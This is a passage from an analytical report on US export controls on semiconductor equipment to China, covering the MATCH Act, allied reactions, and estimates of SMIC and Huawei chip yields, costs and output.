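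Lam's sales suggest another gap in the controls. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million. But its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025, including those not yet restricted when they bought, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggested that newer companies, some with ties to Huawei, had taken over the role of the listed ones. The Commerce Department added several of these newer companies to the Entity List in December 2024. The committee did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

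### Controls on companies or on the whole country

Although they dispute the licences, the Select Committee and BIS both favour country-wide controls. In its 2024 paper, BIS called such controls "more durable and effective" than focusing only on particular companies and reviewing licences case by case. The Select Committee would go much further, with a presumption of denial across China for any equipment that can handle 300mm wafers, the large format that all modern factories use. It would also restrict components for making chip equipment. It wants the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching rules. If they refuse, it wants BIS to claim jurisdiction over their machines on the ground that nearly all the machines contain chips made with American technology.

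A country-wide ban addresses both weaknesses of a company list. Buyers cannot avoid it by setting up a new company with an unfamiliar name, or by ordering a machine for an unrestricted factory and then moving it. The ban also restricts China's older chip production, which American officials had deliberately left alone since 2020. The committee accepts this and regards China's growth in older chips as a threat in itself.

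ASML has called the proposed ban a terrible idea, and its main objection is that the ban would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Digitimes report. China provides about 20% of ASML's sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

American exporters also complain that controls make them lose business to foreign suppliers. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of companies with products stuck in licence review said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want faster licences, and its survey covered many industries besides chip equipment.

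The committee replies that China has been trying to replace foreign equipment since at least 2015 and will continue whatever Washington does. That is a fair answer about China's intentions, but ASML's point is about speed. The committee itself says that Chinese toolmakers cannot succeed without customers and feedback from those customers' engineers, and a ban would push SMIC to buy from them. The committee answers that a partial ban helps the toolmakers more, because Chinese companies can replace the few banned tools and buy the rest abroad. A full ban, it argues, would force them to replace everything at once while fewer new factories were being built.

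Which side is right probably depends on the kind of machine. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mostly outside lithography. Chinese companies already sell etchers, so SMIC could turn to them if foreign etchers were banned. It would have no proven replacement for foreign immersion scanners, though the committee cites reports that SMIC is testing a Chinese prototype.

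### The MATCH Act

In 2026 members of Congress from both parties put much of the committee's programme into a bill called the MATCH Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April, four senators followed with a companion bill on 8 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up on 22 April, as The Next Web reported. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* describes two main parts, a ban on sales of "chokepoint" equipment to anywhere in China and restrictions like those of the Entity List on every factory run by SMIC, Huawei and three other companies, including their subsidiaries and affiliates.

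The original bill named DUV immersion scanners and cryogenic etching tools, but Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed the etching tools. That fits the difference between the two markets, since the scanners are the tools China cannot yet make itself.

The bill would also cut off servicing. This may matter more to SMIC than the ban on sales, because a licence rule for new machines does not affect the ones it already owns. Scanners need regular maintenance and spare parts, and ASML supports its Chinese customers from a repair centre in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing clause critical and adds that no future president could lift the controls alone once they were in a statute.

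The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to show progress towards matching rules. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls itself, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act all year. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch MPs warned Congress directly that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros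 Sefcovic, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. China could also respond under regulations it issued in April 2026, which allow countermeasures against foreign laws that reach beyond their own territory.

The committee wanted a listing to cover a company's affiliates automatically, at a lower ownership threshold than the 50% in BIS's Affiliates Rule. BIS has instead kept that rule suspended.

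The MATCH Act is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills to that package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and negotiators were still working on the MATCH Act's wording in late November.

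## What estimates of yield, cost and output show

SMIC does not publish the yield of its 7nm-class processes or the cost of a 7nm wafer. The available figures come from banks, modelling and unnamed people in the industry, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of a chip or a count of licences. But they are directly relevant to Commerce officials' 2020 forecast, which was about "production levels" at 10nm and below.

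### Reported yields

Most of the estimates concern Huawei's Ascend processors, which run AI models and compete in China with Nvidia's. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of the newest, the Ascend 910C, had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. The newspaper's sources said the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time. Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield, roughly the industry standard for similar chips, as Tsai and Li also noted in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

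Morgan Stanley was more pessimistic. It expected a yield of 30% in 2025 for the older Ascend 910B, rising to 70% by 2027. Zafar reports these figures in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, using a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media. The 70% forecast looks optimistic, since it is above the level the Financial Times described as standard.

The two sources may not have measured the same thing. A 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package, so its yield could mean the share of single dies that work or the share of finished pairs that work. Reports from September 2024 gave yields of 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C. These figures are consistent if the 910C figure counts pairs, because two dies that each have a 50% chance of working will both work 25% of the time, and packaging causes further losses. If the later figure of 40% also counts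 pairs, about 63% of single dies worked.

A teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC, as the research group Epoch AI notes. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million such dies in violation of US export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). TSMC's 7nm process is older and more mature than SMIC's, so a yield figure that combined the two foundries' dies would overstate SMIC's own yield. TSMC's dies may also have contributed to the profit that the Financial Times reported.

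More recent figures are no more reliable. Tom's Hardware reported that four out of five AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, miss their targets, including dies that work but are too slow or need the wrong voltage. Wccftech reported that a social media account claimed yields of 60–70% for SMIC's 5nm-class process, and that a rival account, citing its own undisclosed source, said the claim was invented.

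### Why die size matters

A yield figure means little without the size of the die. In the simplest model, defects fall at random across the wafer and a single defect ruins a die:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Each of the 910C's two dies measures about 665mm², or 6.65cm². If 40% of them work, the defect density is −ln(0.40) / 6.65, or about 0.14 per cm². The table shows what that density and two higher ones would mean for other chips. The first of the higher densities comes from an Epoch AI example that assumed 70% of Huawei's 137mm² phone chips work. The second is a deliberately pessimistic one defect per cm².

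| Die | Area | 0.14 defects per cm² | 0.26 defects per cm² | 1 defect per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa bitcoin miner | 19mm² | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| Typical Huawei phone chip | 140mm² | 82% | 69% | 25% |
| Ascend 950 | 400mm² | 58% | 35% | 2% |
| Ascend 910C | 665mm² | 40% | 18% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that a process bad enough to ruin 999 of every 1,000 Ascend dies would still have given the MinerVa mining chip of 2021 a yield of 82%. SMIC could therefore have made MinerVa with a very poor process, so the chip was little evidence that SMIC could make AI chips. Huawei's phone chips are a better test of the process, and its AI chips are the best test of the three.

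For the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, Huawei replaced the two 665mm² dies with two of about 400mm². Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC once its TSMC dies ran out. In the model, at 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 31 good dies of the larger size, enough for 15 processors, or about 83 of the smaller size, enough for 41. Each new processor contains less silicon, but the area of working silicon per wafer rises by about 60%.

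Actual yield can be higher than the model predicts, because defects tend to cluster, which spares more of the large dies, and because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. It can also be lower, because the model leaves out dies that fail for being too slow. The model also applies one defect density to every chip, although SMIC made the miner on N+1 and the 910C on N+2, and Epoch AI puts the 950 on N+3. The 58% for the Ascend 950 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of its actual yield.

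### What low yield costs

The cost of a good die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of dies that work. At a yield of 40%, each good die costs 1.5 times as much as it would at 60%. SMIC's wafers probably also cost more to make than those of a foundry with EUV, because multi-patterning adds steps, but how much more is uncertain. Wccftech repeats an estimate that using DUV raises the cost of 5nm-class chips by 50%. The estimate comes from the same social media account that disputed the yield rumour. If that estimate and the 40% yield were both right, a good die would cost 2.25 times as much as one from a foundry with EUV and a 60% yield.

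AI chips can still be profitable at low yields. Morgan Stanley estimated that a wafer holds 78 of the 910B dies and that the chip sells for RMB50,000, or about $7,000. At a 30% yield, the 23 working dies would bring in roughly $160,000. Even if SMIC charged $20,000 for the wafer, it would cost Huawei only an eighth of that revenue, though Huawei must also pay for memory and packaging. Huawei can charge this much partly because US controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. The low yield hurts output more than profit, since 55 of the 78 dies on each wafer are wasted.

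Zafar gives the bank's forecast of 2025 sales as RMB58.5 million, which would pay for only 1,170 chips. The bank almost certainly meant RMB58.5 billion.

### How many chips SMIC can make

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this forecast conservative. Morgan Stanley's estimates are far lower, at 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 by 2027, but they cover only AI chips. SMIC also makes phone processors on these lines, and Patel and colleagues thought that these processors, which have smaller dies, made better business sense while yields were poor.

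At 78 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would produce at most about 1.6 million working Ascend dies, not the millions a month they forecast. At a 40% yield, about 620,000 dies a month would work, which is still enough for 3.7 million 910C processors a year.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million processors. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

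The main limit, according to Epoch AI, is memory. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor. Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by type of memory:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, that is not HBM |
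| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but a rough calculation supports its view that SMIC's wafer supply is not what limits Huawei. The 1.07 million 950s need 2.14 million dies, or about 2,200 wafers a month at the yield in the model. The 910Cs would need another 2,300 a month if SMIC made all their dies. Together they would use 7.5% of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast, or 15% if yields were half as good.

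These numbers also make the forecast look high. In October 2026 Huawei announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*). If they all used 140mm² dies with an 82% yield, they took about 7,500 wafers a month on average. Adding the Ascend chips brings Huawei's total to 12,000 wafers a month, a fifth of the forecast capacity, and no other SMIC customer is known to order advanced chips on that scale. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill.

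Part of the answer may be that Huawei gets priority over its rivals at SMIC, so memory limits Huawei while wafers limit everyone else. But a shortage this wide suggests that SMIC has less capacity than Patel and colleagues expected, or that its yields are worse than those used in the model. These explanations are hard to distinguish using public evidence.

Output is still far more than a token amount. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on DUV machines, projects that China will be able to print millions of advanced processor dies this year. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, since 1.5 million Ascends contain about 3 million dies. SMIC can make 7nm-class chips in volume even if Huawei produces very little computing power compared with Nvidia.

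The memory shortage results mostly from a different policy, the US restriction on HBM sales to all of China in December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the rule took effect. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out, keeping Huawei below a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's higher figure is possible because half of this year's processors don't use HBM, which gives them lower memory bandwidth. The gap with Nvidia is therefore strong evidence that controls as a whole have limited China's AI chips, but little evidence of the effect of SMIC's place on the Entity List.

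### SMIC's accounts

SMIC's results show that advanced chips are not making the company as a whole lose money, as they might if 7nm production were badly uneconomic. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record, up 33.9% on a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the wafers, rose from 22.0% to 29.9%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity.

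SMIC's reported results can't show whether 7nm makes money. The company divides its revenue by region, wafer size and the kind of product its chips go into, with no separate category for 7nm or AI chips. Even the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast would be only 12% of SMIC's capacity, which the company measures in 200mm-equivalent wafers. If 7nm brought in a fifth of revenue and earned no gross profit, a gross margin of about 37% on everything else would still produce the reported overall margin of 29.9%.

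Other factors also explain the rise in margin better than success at 7nm does. SMIC credits fuller factories and a change in its mix of products. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment already bought, makes up about 42% of its cost of sales, so each extra wafer adds much more revenue than cost. Ma reported that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the quarter's unexpected growth to AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Foundries generally make such chips on older processes. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC was also raising its wafer prices during a shortage, and argues that US sanctions have given it a captive market for AI chips.

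The accounts also contain hints in the other direction. SMIC expects its margin to fall to 26–28% in the fourth quarter but gave no reason in its results, according to 凤凰网. Earlier in the year, TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) relayed reports that 7nm yields were reducing margins. A government that wants domestic AI chips may accept such losses for years. TrendForce also describes central and local authorities pressing chipmakers to expand advanced production, which suggests that SMIC's 7nm output doesn't depend on profit alone.

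### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they pushed China to build its own industry sooner. This argument appeared in a September 2026 TechRadar headline, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. TechRadar was summarising a South China Morning Post story, which drew on Morgan Stanley's analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies listing in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Morgan Stanley counted 21 such companies in 2026, 19 of them closely tied to semiconductors.

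The original data track companies raising money and don't show whether any chokepoint has been removed. A company can list years before it has a competitive product. The share can also rise because fewer companies of other kinds go public, and Chinese regulators influence which companies can. The analysis is fair evidence that capital is moving into chip equipment and materials, but TechRadar's further suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware doesn't follow from it.

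*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls introduced since 2022 "clearly accelerated" a drive for self-reliance that Beijing had begun long before, but made limited progress towards their goals. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, goes further and denies that the bans slowed China at all. He cites a European Commission study in which US chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% while China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. But the study's figures begin three years before SMIC was added to the Entity List, and they cover chips of every kind. Most of China's growth has been in older chips, which the 2020 terms deliberately left alone.

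Epoch AI, by contrast, concludes that the controls have had a lasting effect, making progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. It expects SMIC to get no further than 5nm-class density before the end of the decade, with TSMC's best process remaining about twice as dense throughout. Huawei's AI chips would then stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. This forecast depends heavily on China not producing its own EUV machine in the meantime.

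Export controls can lead China to invest more in its own chipmaking tools and replace foreign ones faster, yet still leave it making fewer and worse chips in the long run than it would have with foreign tools. Wessner (2026) takes roughly this position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment at home.

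A Chinese replacement for the machines that matter most would change the balance, but progress so far is incomplete. Ma reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main maker of lithography machines, displayed a new scanner in November 2026 and said that several units had run reliably on customers' production lines. But the scanner is a dry machine, so it cannot replace the immersion scanners that SMIC uses for its advanced chips.

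Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also reportedly begun making 7nm chips with Huawei's involvement, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei is building its own factories, whose combined output could eventually exceed SMIC's. Both companies face the same multi-patterning and yield problems as SMIC, but they would make China's supply of advanced chips less dependent on a single listed company.
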